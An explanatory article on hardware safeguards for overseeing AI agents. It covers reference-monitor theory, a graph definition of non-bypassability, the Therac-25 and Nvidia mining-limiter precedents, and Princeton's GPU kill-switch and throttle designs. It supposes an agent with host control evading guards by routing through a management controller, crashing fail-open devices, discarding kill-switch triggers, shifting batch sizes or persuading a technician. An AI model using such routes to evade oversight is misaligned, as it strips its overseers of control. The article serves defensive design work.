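# Non-bypassable hardware safeguards for AI oversight

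## What it means for a safeguard to be non-bypassable

A hardware safeguard for AI oversight is a device that watches or limits an AI system from outside the software the system can reach. It might be a circuit inside the chip that runs the model, a card between a server and its network, or a box on a cable. Its appeal is that the AI cannot go around it, a property engineers call non-bypassability. The idea goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force.

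Suppose a company runs an AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools that let it execute commands and send messages, on one of its servers. On the same server, it installs a program that reads the agent's commands and refuses the dangerous ones. This safeguard is bypassable because anyone with administrator rights on the server can kill the program, edit its configuration, or open a network connection that it does not inspect. If the agent gains those rights, through a flaw in the operating system or a password left in a script, it can do the same, however good the program is at recognizing dangerous commands.

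Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the same weakness with a human in the agent's place. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Computer security at the time mostly meant keeping outsiders out, but this threat came from a legitimate user, who could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, called this person the malicious user, partly to avoid arguments about motive, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee call for the same defence. Likewise, an engineer can ask what an AI agent with a command line could do to a safeguard without first settling whether it has intentions.

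### The reference monitor and its four properties

As a defence, Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device. One can picture the permissions as a table with users and programs down the side and files and devices across the top, where each cell lists the permitted operations (read, write, execute). When a program tries to write to a file, the monitor looks up the cell and allows or blocks the write.

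Anderson placed three requirements on the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that someone can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked. Any program exempt from it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other requirements. And it must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works or that it always runs.

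A Honeywell computer of the period, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, met none of these requirements. Its hardware had a bounds register, a circuit that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or print anything, and most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended the bounds check, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, the monitor contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, Anderson noted only that several teams had already broken in.

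Later engineers expanded the three requirements to four. In *High-Assurance Security/Safety on HPEC Systems*, a 2004 workshop presentation, Beckwith and Vanfleet listed the characteristics of a reference monitor as non-bypassable, evaluatable (others write evaluable), always invoked and tamper-proof, or NEAT. The presentation was about MILS, an approach to secure design that splits a system into small isolated components. Anderson had partly anticipated the non-bypassable requirement by asking for proof that the mechanism "cannot be circumvented". The control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which comes from the US government's catalogue of security controls, still has only three requirements.

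*MILS Virtualization for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Kleidermacher and Wolf) defines "non-bypassable" and "always invoked" as separate properties among the four, though many writers treat them as the same. The difference matters for hardware. A safeguard is non-bypassable if information can flow only along the paths that the designers defined. "Always invoked" means that the monitor must check every operation every time.

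A safeguard is non-bypassable if nothing can get around it, which is different from being always invoked or tamper-proof. A card on a server's only network cable that inspects just the first message of each connection is non-bypassable, but it is not always invoked, because most of the traffic goes unchecked. If the card inspects every message but the server has a second cable, the check always runs on the traffic that reaches the card, but the agent can bypass it by using the other cable. If the server has only one cable and the card inspects every message, but the card's administrator password is in a file on the server, the card is non-bypassable and always invoked but not tamper-proof, because the agent can log in and rewrite its rules.

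Evaluability is the property whose absence is hardest to notice, because a safeguard without it may work perfectly for years. Kleidermacher and Wolf put the limit for the most demanding evaluations at about 5,000 lines of code. They also described attacks that Joanna Rutkowska's team presented in 2008 against Xen, a hypervisor (software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones). One attack got in through a memory error in Flask, an optional layer meant to make Xen more secure. Kleidermacher and Wolf worked for a company that sold a rival product built on a small kernel, so their low opinion of commercial hypervisors in general deserves less weight, but the Flask example doesn't depend on that opinion.

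### A definition

To make "every route" precise, draw the system as a graph. The nodes are its components: programs, processors, memories, network ports. An arrow runs from one node to another wherever the one can send the other data, a command or any other signal. Call the monitored software *s*. Call the protected effect *t*; this is the outcome that the safeguard exists to control, such as data leaving the building. Call the enforcement point *g*, the place where the safeguard can block, slow or stop things. Then:

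> The safeguard *g* is non-bypassable with respect to *s* and *t* if deleting *g* and all its arrows leaves no path from *s* to *t*.

If the safeguard consists of several components, delete all of them at once.

Here is an example with four nodes. A server runs the agent. A guard, which inspects outgoing traffic, sits on the cable between the server and the internet. The server also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians restart the machine from a distance, and the server can send it commands over an internal connection. The arrows are:

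- server → guard
- guard → internet
- server → management controller

A guard between a server and the internet is non-bypassable if removing it from the network diagram leaves no path between them. Suppose the server can also reach a management controller, but the controller has no route to the internet that avoids the guard. The guard is then non-bypassable. If a technician plugs the controller's own network port into the nearest switch to fix a fault from home, and forgets to unplug it, the server can reach the internet through the controller. The guard can now be bypassed, even though it still inspects every message that reaches it and its logs look the same as before.

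The company can fix this by removing the cable, running it through the guard, or declaring the management controller part of the safeguard. If it does the last, Anderson's rule about exempt programs applies, and the controller must meet the same standards as the guard.

Security engineers have reasoned this way for some time. *Separation and Integration in MILS* (Rushby, 2008) describes an encryption device that takes readable messages from a "red" network and sends them out encrypted on a "black" one. The address on each message has to stay readable so that the black network can deliver it. The design therefore has four components: red, black, a crypto unit, and a small unit, confusingly named the bypass, that passes only addresses and similar data. Crucially, red has no direct connection to black. The safeguard consists of the crypto unit and the bypass together, because removing the crypto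 unit alone leaves a path from red to black through the bypass, while removing both leaves none.

The drawing also shows the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work correctly for the safeguard to hold. If all four components run as ordinary software on one processor, the base includes the operating system, the network software and everything else on the machine. If the components are separated, it shrinks to the crypto unit, the bypass and the simple environment that each of them runs in, and the red and black sides can run any software.

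A graph can be misleading even if it includes every cable. Rushby noted that if the black side could read all of the bypass unit's memory, it could read messages from the red side before they had been filtered. Those messages would pass through the unit without being checked, so a node in the graph has to represent the check itself, not the unit that contains it.

Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues (2008), in *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing*, described a subtler leak of this kind in early systems that followed Anderson's scheme. A program with permission to read a secret file encodes the secret in its choice of which unclassified files to open. It then gives up the secret file, lowers its own clearance, and checks which unclassified files it still has access to. This lets it recover the secret and write it into an unclassified file. The monitor approves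 every step, but the information travels through the monitor's own records of who has access to what. Boettcher and colleagues also found that practical needs weaken non-bypassability. The designers of KSOS, one of these early systems, had to exempt printing, backup and parts of the network connection from the check. To claim that a safeguard is non-bypassable is to claim that no path around it exists, so testing the claim largely means searching for paths that the design doesn't show.

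The definition uses the enforcement point, which may be separate from the monitor, the component that observes the software and decides whether something is wrong. A monitor that receives only a copy of the traffic may miss nothing, but deleting it from the graph cuts no path. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a related distinction between oversight, which often detects failures after the event, and control, which aims to prevent them. They argue that any preventive form of oversight needs control somewhere, and that some systems run too fast for a person to intervene in time. If an agent can send a file in a fraction of a second, the file will have left before anyone can respond to an alarm.

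The enforcement point should also fail closed, meaning that it stops the protected activity when the safeguard loses power or contact, or cannot determine whether the activity is allowed. Some network devices do the opposite and connect their two sides directly when they crash, so that business can continue. Removing such a device from a diagram cuts the path, but crashing the real device opens one, so an agent that can overload it can bypass it. When the enforcement point fails closed, faults such as a blown fuse also halt legitimate work, so operators will be tempted to disable this behavior.

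How well a monitor recognises harm does not depend on whether it can be bypassed. A guard that sits on the only cable and approves every message cannot be bypassed, but it offers no protection. Whether more computing power would make it better at recognising harm is a separate question.

### Which adversary?

A threat model is a statement of who the adversary is and what they can reach and alter. It determines which arrows the adversary can add to the graph and which nodes they can rewrite, so the same safeguard can be non-bypassable under one threat model and easy to avoid under another. Three adversaries matter most for AI oversight.

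The weakest adversary is an agent running as software with ordinary rights. It can run programs and use the operating system's services, but it cannot change the operating system. A check inside the operating system can therefore be non-bypassable against this adversary without special hardware.

Software that starts with ordinary rights may gain more. Anderson's explanation of why still makes sense. The operating systems of the day ran with memory protection suspended because they needed access to the whole machine, so every part of a program of 100,000 or more instructions had to be correct. An attacker with a single usable flaw gained supervisory control and could add to the operating system or temporarily replace parts of it. Software that controls the whole host is a much stronger adversary. It can rewrite any program on the server, including the one that checks it, and send any command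 that the processor can send to any attached device. Every check that runs on the host is then lost, and the only safeguards left are those that the host's processor cannot reach or change.

A person with physical access can move a cable, pull out a card, swap a chip or press a reset button, and can therefore create almost any path around a safeguard. Anderson's reference monitor leaves out this adversary because it assumes adequate physical security, along with reliable identification of users and protected communications. Yet the second volume of Anderson's report lists alteration by hand, as well as by program, among the things that destroy a monitor's integrity. Locks, seals and enclosures offer only partial protection, which is why engineers prefer to speak of tamper resistance. The distinction between threats from software and threats from people also doesn't always hold, because an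 AI agent could persuade a technician to plug in a cable.

Calling a device non-bypassable is incomplete without naming the attacker it resists. For most hardware proposed for AI oversight, the attacker that matters is software that controls the whole host, because software safeguards on the same machine fail against it.

### What hardware adds, and what it leaves open

Hardware can withstand an adversary that controls the host partly because a separate device can have its own memory, at addresses that no instruction on the host's processor can refer to. On Anderson's machines, by contrast, the check and the attacker's program shared one memory, and only a setting kept them apart. A device can also lack any interface that software can see. For example, software cannot send commands to a timer that is fixed to cut the power after an hour and has no driver or network address.

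A safeguard can also be a device on the only connection between two systems. Rushby mentions the example of the data diode, which lets data through in one direction only. Some versions have a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side. Software on the receiving side can't make the sensor emit light, so it can't send data back through the diode.

Engineers call a safeguard out-of-band when it runs on separate hardware and connections that the monitored software does not control. Applying the term correctly requires checking each connection and its direction. The management controller in the four-node example is a separate computer with its own network port, and people would ordinarily call it out-of-band. The agent could still get out through it because the server could send it commands.

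Being hardware does not by itself make a device non-bypassable. A timer or a diode can be pure circuitry, but a device that inspects traffic and applies rules almost always contains a processor. That processor runs firmware, the software built into a device, and firmware has bugs, accepts updates and reads its settings from somewhere. If the updates arrive through the host, an adversary that controls the host can send the safeguard malicious updates, and only the device's check on updates can stop them.

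Anderson had the same reservation about the most promising hardware of 1972, machines that checked each memory reference against descriptors, which are small records of what memory a program may access. The study recommended the design but declined to call it secure in itself. On one of these machines, the Burroughs 6700, user programs could get at some of the descriptors that the hardware checked against, so it was very difficult to be sure that nobody had altered them.

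A safeguard can be compromised before the device is switched on. Anderson warned that when a manufacturer maintains the software, the customer cannot rule out a hidden trap door. Kleidermacher and Wolf accordingly extend the tamper-proof requirement to development and delivery. The trusted computing base of a guard card therefore includes its firmware, the keys that sign its updates, and the people who hold those keys.

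Attestation addresses part of this worry. A device that supports attestation holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement about which hardware and software it is running. An inspector can compare the statement with a list of approved versions to tell whether someone has replaced the firmware, provided that the key has stayed secret and the part of the device that does the measuring is sound. A valid signature doesn't show that the approved firmware is free of flaws. Attestation also covers only the node, not the arrows around it, so the guard in the four-node example could still have produced a valid attestation after the technician plugged in the cable.

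## Two precedents: radiotherapy interlocks and a cryptocurrency-mining limiter

Hardware limits existed long before anyone proposed them for AI, and real events have tested some of them. Two radiotherapy machines of the 1980s, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, shared a software fault. It killed two patients on the Therac-25 but only blew fuses on the Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks. In 2021 Nvidia put a limiter on some of its graphics cards to slow cryptocurrency mining, and a mining company found a way to bypass it the following year.

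### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

A radiotherapy accelerator produces a narrow electron beam that is dangerous to tissue in its raw form. To treat a shallow tumor, the machine spreads the beam with scanning magnets and points it at the patient. To treat a deeper one, it fires the beam at a target that converts the electrons into X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter then evens out. The filter absorbs so much that X-ray mode needs about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. A machine with both modes can therefore do great harm if it produces the X-ray current while the target and filter are out of the beam's path.

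Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, used lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct how two radiotherapy machines guarded against accidents. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR made one of them, the Therac-20, by adding a minicomputer for convenience to an accelerator that already worked without one. They kept the original safety hardware. Independent protective circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks kept the machine from running in an unsafe state.

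AECL designed the Therac-25 without CGR and built it around the same type of computer from the start. It left out some of the older safety hardware and used software checks for many of its functions. Three small switches still registered the position of the turntable that carried the magnets, the target and the filter, and ion chambers measured the dose. But these sensors sent their readings to the computer, and the software controlled whether the beam could come on. The safeguard was therefore part of the same software whose errors it had to stop. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

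Eleven Therac-25s went into service, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. Three died from the effects, two in Tyler, Texas, in 1986 and one in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. The Yakima patient already had terminal cancer. A fourth patient, in Hamilton, Ontario, died of cancer, and the other two survived with lasting injuries.

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but a programming error made the software stop checking for edits early in that period. If the operator finished correcting the entry within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. One patient was prescribed 180 rads and received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second.

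The radiation saturated the ion chambers, so the display showed an underdose. The machine paused, and the operator pressed the key to resume treatment, which fired the beam again. Operators normally resumed after a pause. They could do so with one key up to five times in a row, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

The 1987 Yakima accident had a different cause and is an example of a check that was not always invoked. During setup, the software ran the same routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient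 with a light. The patient was supposed to receive 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. Leveson and Turner recount that the center used the machine to train students, and that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived, sometimes three times a week, and then gave no trouble for months. New students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented and found that certain sequences of edits coincided with blown fuses, which he traced to the bug behind the Tyler accidents. AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. But the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug did not expose any patient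 to radiation.

This comes close to a controlled comparison. The same error occurred in related software, on the same type of computer, in machines with the same kind of beam. It stopped the machine that had independent circuits and killed two people on the machine that lacked them. Borger linked the edits directly to the blown fuses, so the conclusion doesn't depend on comparing injury counts, which could differ by luck.

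But the machines differed in more than their interlocks. The Therac-25 also had a higher maximum energy, a new way of accelerating electrons and software that did more of the work. The shared bug explains only the Tyler accidents. Nobody can determine which software errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses, so the comparison can't show how many of the six overdoses the old interlocks would have prevented. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official investigation took place, so information about how AECL developed the software is also patchy.

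The interlocks also hid the bug. The Chicago machine had been blowing fuses since the center acquired it, but a blown fuse was only a nuisance, and nobody traced the problem to the software until people had died elsewhere. Meanwhile, AECL had reused routines from the Therac-20 in a machine that lacked the circuits that had kept them harmless. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software in it. A safeguard that stops dangerous actions should therefore also record them so that people can find the cause.

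AECL had several chances to put independent hardware back. After the Hamilton overdose in July 1985, a consultant and the Canadian radiation authority both called for a separate device to verify the turntable's position. AECL instead changed the switches and the software, after which four more overdoses occurred. It had claimed that the change improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault.

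In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. AECL agreed to add a turntable interlock and a circuit, independent of the software, that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The software's check had required three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a lethal dose.

Edward Miller of the FDA would not say that every software error was gone, but he was confident that the new hardware and software features would prevent catastrophic consequences. An independent circuit makes such a position reasonable because it removes the software from the trusted computing base for the danger that the circuit covers. Engineers can then vouch for the limit on the beam without proving that thousands of instructions are correct.

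Not all engineers have adopted this lesson. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson observed that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Nvidia's limiter had a similar weakness.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 people could earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, by having computers repeatedly calculate a mathematical function called a hash. Graphics cards did this well, and miners were buying cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. In response, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect signs of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent. (A driver is the program through which a computer operates the card.) Miners could buy a separate line of products instead.

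Some observers doubted that a limit in a driver would last. Bryan Del Rizzo, Nvidia's public relations director for the cards, replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware "prevents removal of the hash rate limiter", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

Nvidia published few technical details, but the general arrangement is clear. The driver detected mining and helped to slow it. The rest of the handshake used digital signatures, which only the holder of Nvidia's secret key could produce, to keep altered drivers and firmware off the card. The hardware's main role was therefore to check that the software was genuine.

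Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, described how the company gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter, so an RTX 3060 could mine at full speed. Nvidia confirmed that the release contained internal development code that removed the limiter "in some configurations", and withdrew it. By then copies were in circulation, and the driver had no expiry date. The damage was partial because some of the driver's other checks still worked and large mining operations mostly used Linux, where this driver didn't help.

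The card accepted the driver without anyone breaking the handshake, because the driver carried a valid Nvidia signature. The signature proved that the driver came from Nvidia, but not that it contained the limiter. Nvidia's release process was part of the trusted computing base, so one mistake there was enough to remove the limit.

Nvidia then repaired the limiter in two ways. It released another driver, version 466.27, that restored the limit (Laptop Mag, *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*). Owners could still use the faulty driver it had released by accident, so Nvidia also changed the firmware on cards it was about to make. The new firmware required a minimum driver version, which ruled out older drivers without the limit (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070*). Nvidia also extended the limiter to three more models, under the label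 "Lite Hash Rate", but only for newly manufactured cards (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). The new cards still depended on a driver to detect and slow mining.

Recognizing Ethereum mining was the easier part. It consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory, and Smith explained that this makes it easy to tell apart from games and other kinds of computing. Smith had not seen the limiter slow down anything else on the RTX 3060.

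In May 2022, The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* reported that NiceHash, a mining software company, claimed to have lifted the limit completely on some cards. An earlier program that promised full speed had turned out to be malware, but according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, several outlets tested NiceHash's software and confirmed that it worked. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* later reported the company's claim that every card in the RTX 30 series was either fully or 90 percent unlocked, including models with a newer version of the limiter.

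The limiter on the revised cards lasted a little under a year before anyone removed it completely, although miners had found partial ways around it earlier. The delay may have helped Nvidia, because Ethereum was expected to abandon mining soon, but it is much weaker protection than a limiter that nobody can remove.

### Why one held and the other failed

The Therac-20's protective circuits ran no program, so software errors did not affect them. They could not check a prescription or detect a typing error, but they stopped a beam that the software had commanded. Nvidia's limiter was more sophisticated because it could distinguish one kind of computation from the others a card might run. However, its enforcement depended on software on the owner's computer, and changing that software could undo it.

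Design explains only part of the difference, because the two safeguards faced very different threats. The Therac-20's interlocks guarded against software bugs, which do not search for another way to turn on a beam. The mining limiter faced owners who did search for workarounds, and who had the cards in their possession, full control of the computers and a financial motive, which Smith put at around $5 a day for each unthrottled RTX 3060. A hospital technician determined to defeat the Therac-20's interlocks could probably have done so with a few tools. The Therac case is therefore evidence about faulty software, and perhaps about software that an attacker has taken over, since a program cannot rewire a circuit, but not about owners who want to remove the limit.

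AECL's engineers also had an easier quantity to control. An unsafe beam differs physically from a safe one, so a simple circuit can respond to the difference. A game and a mining program use the same chip and the same electricity, so telling them apart requires examining what the chip is doing. Anyone who wants to throttle AI workloads without slowing other computing faces the same problem. Nvidia could have avoided it with a fixed circuit that slowed every calculation by half. That limit would have been much harder to remove with software, but it would have made the card much less useful to the gamers the limiter was meant to help.

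## A kill switch and a throttle inside the GPU

In 2026, researchers and students at Princeton University designed two safeguards that, unlike Nvidia's driver-based limiter, would be built into the circuits of the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. One is a kill switch, which stops or slows the chip when it receives a secret message. The other is a throttle, which slows the chip by degrees. Both would act quickly and take up very little of the chip. But each acts only if a message reaches it, and software that controls the host computer may be able to block that message.

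### The kill switch

Emergency shutdown is routine in some industries. In refineries and chemical plants, for example, safety systems halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*). Powerful AI systems have no single plug to pull because they run across many machines, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are therefore building layers of software that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources those agents need.

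Software safeguards run in the same layer as the models they constrain. In an undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) therefore designed a circuit inside the GPU that would disable or slow its computing when a trusted monitor outside the chip sent a trigger. No driver can switch the circuit off, because it has no commands that software can call.

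This makes it hard for the monitor to reach the circuit too. Forzani's solution was to have the circuit listen in on ordinary traffic. A GPU first writes its results to caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip, and the data then travels to the main memory over a set of wires called a bus. A tap on the bus, placed after the caches, sees what the chip writes to memory, and neither the operating system nor the model can see the tap. The trigger is 64 bytes of data on that bus. It works as follows:

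1. The monitor prepares the trigger with a secret key that the chip also stores. The method, ChaCha20-Poly1305, encrypts the message and adds a tag, a short code calculated from the message and the key.
2. The 64 bytes reach the GPU, which writes them to memory, and the circuit sees them at the tap.
3. The circuit recalculates the tag with its own copy of the key. If the sender lacked the key, or if anyone has changed the message, the tags do not match and the circuit does nothing.
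4. The circuit checks the trigger against a replay counter, which rules out triggers that it has already accepted.
5. If both checks succeed, the circuit changes the state of the switch.

The counter matters because one trigger turns the restriction on and the next turns it off. Without the counter, an agent that had saved a copy of the trigger used to stop a chip could restart the chip by having the same 64 bytes written to memory again.

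Forzani wrote the circuit in register-transfer-level code, which engineers use to describe a chip before manufacturing it, and added it to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine triggers, rejected replayed ones and toggled correctly in both designs. Checking a trigger took about 1,376 clock cycles, which would be just under a microsecond at 1,410 MHz, the clock speed of Nvidia's A100 data-center GPU. The cryptographic circuit would occupy less than one millionth of a GPU's area. Neither TinyGPU nor VortexGPU is a commercial AI chip, so these results show that the logic works and is small, but not that it would fit easily into an Nvidia product.

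The circuit has no software interface in the sense that software can't give it commands, but it examines what the chip writes to memory, so any program on the GPU can present it with false triggers. A program has practically no chance of guessing a valid tag, so the protection depends on the key staying secret and on the circuit handling bad input correctly. Each check takes over a thousand cycles, so the designers of a real chip would also have to make sure that a program couldn't make the circuit miss a genuine trigger by keeping it busy with false ones.

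Getting the trigger to the chip was harder. An agent that controls the host can inspect incoming data and discard anything that looks like a trigger, and 64 bytes of encrypted data are fairly conspicuous. Forzani therefore tried to hide them in prose. Language models turn text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Forzani's program generated sentences whose embeddings encoded the trigger's bytes. Recovering the bytes required running a full transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so a simple filter would not find them.

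Forzani tested this disguise and found two weaknesses. Perplexity analysis, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, could pick out the sentences because they read unnaturally. The decoding program's GPU use could also be distinguished from a model's normal operation. Forzani left both problems for future work. The first looks especially serious when the adversary is itself a language model, because such models learn in training to estimate how likely a sentence is.

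### The throttle

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani, Malek and Wentzlaff, 2026) argues that a full shutdown makes sense if a threat is certain and severe, but that people usually can't tell whether a model has bad intentions. A shutdown also stops every other program on the chip. The paper proposes slowing the model in proportion to the suspicion. The model then either takes longer to produce work of the same quality, which gives people time to investigate, or is replaced by a smaller, less capable one to keep up the speed.

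Language models run in two phases that use a GPU differently. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, using large matrix multiplications that keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy and reuse data many times. In decode, it produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step involves little arithmetic, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

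The data comes from several layers of memory. Each GPU core has its own small shared memory. All the cores use a larger L2 cache, and beyond that is the main memory, which is larger still but much slower. For prefill, Ma and Forzani chose two throttles that restrict the flow of data and one that restricts cache space. For decode, they chose one that adds delay.

The cache-size throttle shrinks the usable L2 cache. Each piece of data can go into one of 16 slots, called ways, and the throttle closes some of them to new data. With two ways open, the cache has one-eighth of its normal capacity for new data. Prefill slows down because the cache discards data that the model is about to use again, and the chip has to fetch it from main memory. Decode is barely affected because it keeps little data in the cache.

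The latency throttle holds each request to the L2 cache in a buffer for a set number of extra cycles. Here the effects are reversed, and decode slows more than prefill, because the cores have plenty of other calculations to do while they wait in prefill but few in decode.

The bandwidth throttle limits how often the cache can respond. A counter issues one credit every few cycles, and each response uses one. The shared-memory throttle similarly limits memory access inside the cores. Shared memory has 32 banks, which can normally each serve one request per cycle. The throttle makes groups of banks take turns, so at the deepest setting only four requests get through per cycle. Malek first developed this throttle and built it in circuit-level code in *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), another Princeton undergraduate thesis.

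Ma and Forzani compared these and other options using AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, configured to resemble an A100. They ran the matrix multiplications that account for most of a language model's running time, with dimensions taken from DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They cut each resource in steps to one-eighth of its normal level, or raised delays to eight times normal. They defined performance as one divided by running time, so an 80 percent loss means the work takes five times as long.

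| Throttle | Loss in prefill at deepest cut | Loss in decode at deepest cut | Added flip-flops | Time to settle in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | about 80,000 cycles |
| L2 cache latency | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | not reported |
| L2 cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
| Shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | none | about 5,000 cycles |

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and counting flip-flops gives a rough idea of how much hardware a throttle adds. For the cache-size throttle, each of the cache's 40 banks needs a record of which ways are open at each of eight throttle levels, with one bit per way:

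> 16 ways × 8 levels × 40 banks = 5,120 flip-flops

Ma and Forzani describe this total as the figure for each level, but the formula already covers all eight levels, and one level needs only 640 transistors. The latency and bandwidth throttles need about twice as many transistors as the cache-size throttle because each bank also needs a 256-bit buffer. For latency, the buffer and an 11-bit counter come to (11 + 256) × 40 = 10,680, slightly above the paper's stated ceiling of roughly 10,000. The formula allows for only one delayed request per bank, so a version that had to hold many requests at once would need more. Even several times this amount would be trivial on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

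The throttles also take effect quickly. Ma and Forzani let the prefill program reach a steady speed, applied each cut, and tracked how many instructions the chip completed per cycle. The shared-memory throttle settled fastest. The cache-size throttle took longest because data in the closed ways remains readable, so the cut takes full effect only once the program moves on to other data. They put its settling time at 80,000 cycles, or about 50 milliseconds on an A100. But 80,000 cycles at 1,410 MHz last about 57 microseconds, roughly a thousandth of that figure.

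The mistake makes the throttle look slower than it is, but this would rarely matter in practice because people take far longer to decide whether to use it. Axios reported that OpenAI's responders pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The more important gap is in decode, the phase in which an agent writes its commands. The latency throttle is the strongest option there, but the simulation didn't show how long it takes to settle, because the chip kept issuing instructions at a similar rate and the delay accumulated at the end of the run.

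Unlike the mining limiter, these throttles work without detecting the workload, because they restrict parts of the chip that language models depend on heavily. Ma and Forzani tested six other GPU programs, including scientific and graphics software, which generally slowed far less than the language models. The exception was FDTD3d, a scientific program that also relies on shared memory and slowed down under the shared-memory throttle. Disabling cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. Slowing the clock of the chip's internal network had the largest effect on prefill, cutting performance by 87 percent, but Ma and Forzani set this option aside because it would affect all kinds of work.

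Six programs are too few to show that other users of a GPU would be safe from side effects. An adversary could also exploit the throttles' selectivity. The latency throttle works on small batches and the other three on large ones, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024 matrix rows, so software that controls how the chip groups requests could shift the work to batch sizes where the active throttle is weakest. An operator could respond by applying two throttles together, though their effects don't simply multiply. If two throttles that each halve performance were independent, a quarter of the performance would remain. Most pairs left more performance than independent throttles would, because they restricted the same bottleneck. In prefill, a smaller cache combined with slower main memory left less, because the smaller cache sent more requests to the slower memory.

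### What the Princeton work tested and what it assumed

Ma and Forzani describe their throttle as non-bypassable, but their experiments did not test whether it can be bypassed. The experiments, run on a simulated chip, measured how much each throttle slows a model, how fast it takes effect and how it affects other programs. They calculated the hardware overhead from formulas. Forzani's circuit-level tests showed that the kill switch handles triggers correctly, but they did not show that it can't be bypassed.

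The claim of non-bypassability comes from the threat model. The adversary can be an AI agent, a malicious person or both. The agent may run any code on the host and rewrite its own GPU programs, and the person may have physical access to the chip. But Ma and Forzani assume that neither can alter the chip's circuits, and that the throttles have no interface visible to software. These assumptions directly imply that neither can bypass the throttles, and Ma and Forzani refer back to them when they discuss circumvention. Haiyue Ma's undated project note adds a third assumption, that the manufacturing process is mostly safe from malicious interference.

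These assumptions are plausible against a software adversary, but someone would have to ensure that they hold. Every throttle has an input that selects its level, and Ma and Forzani leave open what would control that input on a real chip. To keep costs down, they based the throttles on mechanisms that processors already contain. One resembles Intel's Cache Allocation Technology, which operating systems normally configure to divide a cache between programs. A manufacturer that adapts such a mechanism would have to remove the existing software controls and check whether firmware or a test port can reach the new ones. Software can also sometimes affect hardware without an official interface. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes an attack that changes bits in a GPU's memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells, although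 this doesn't show that the same attack would work on a throttle's flip-flops.

The assumption that people cannot alter the chip is weaker, because an owner with a well-equipped laboratory may be able to do so. The Princeton designs therefore offer little assurance against a determined owner.

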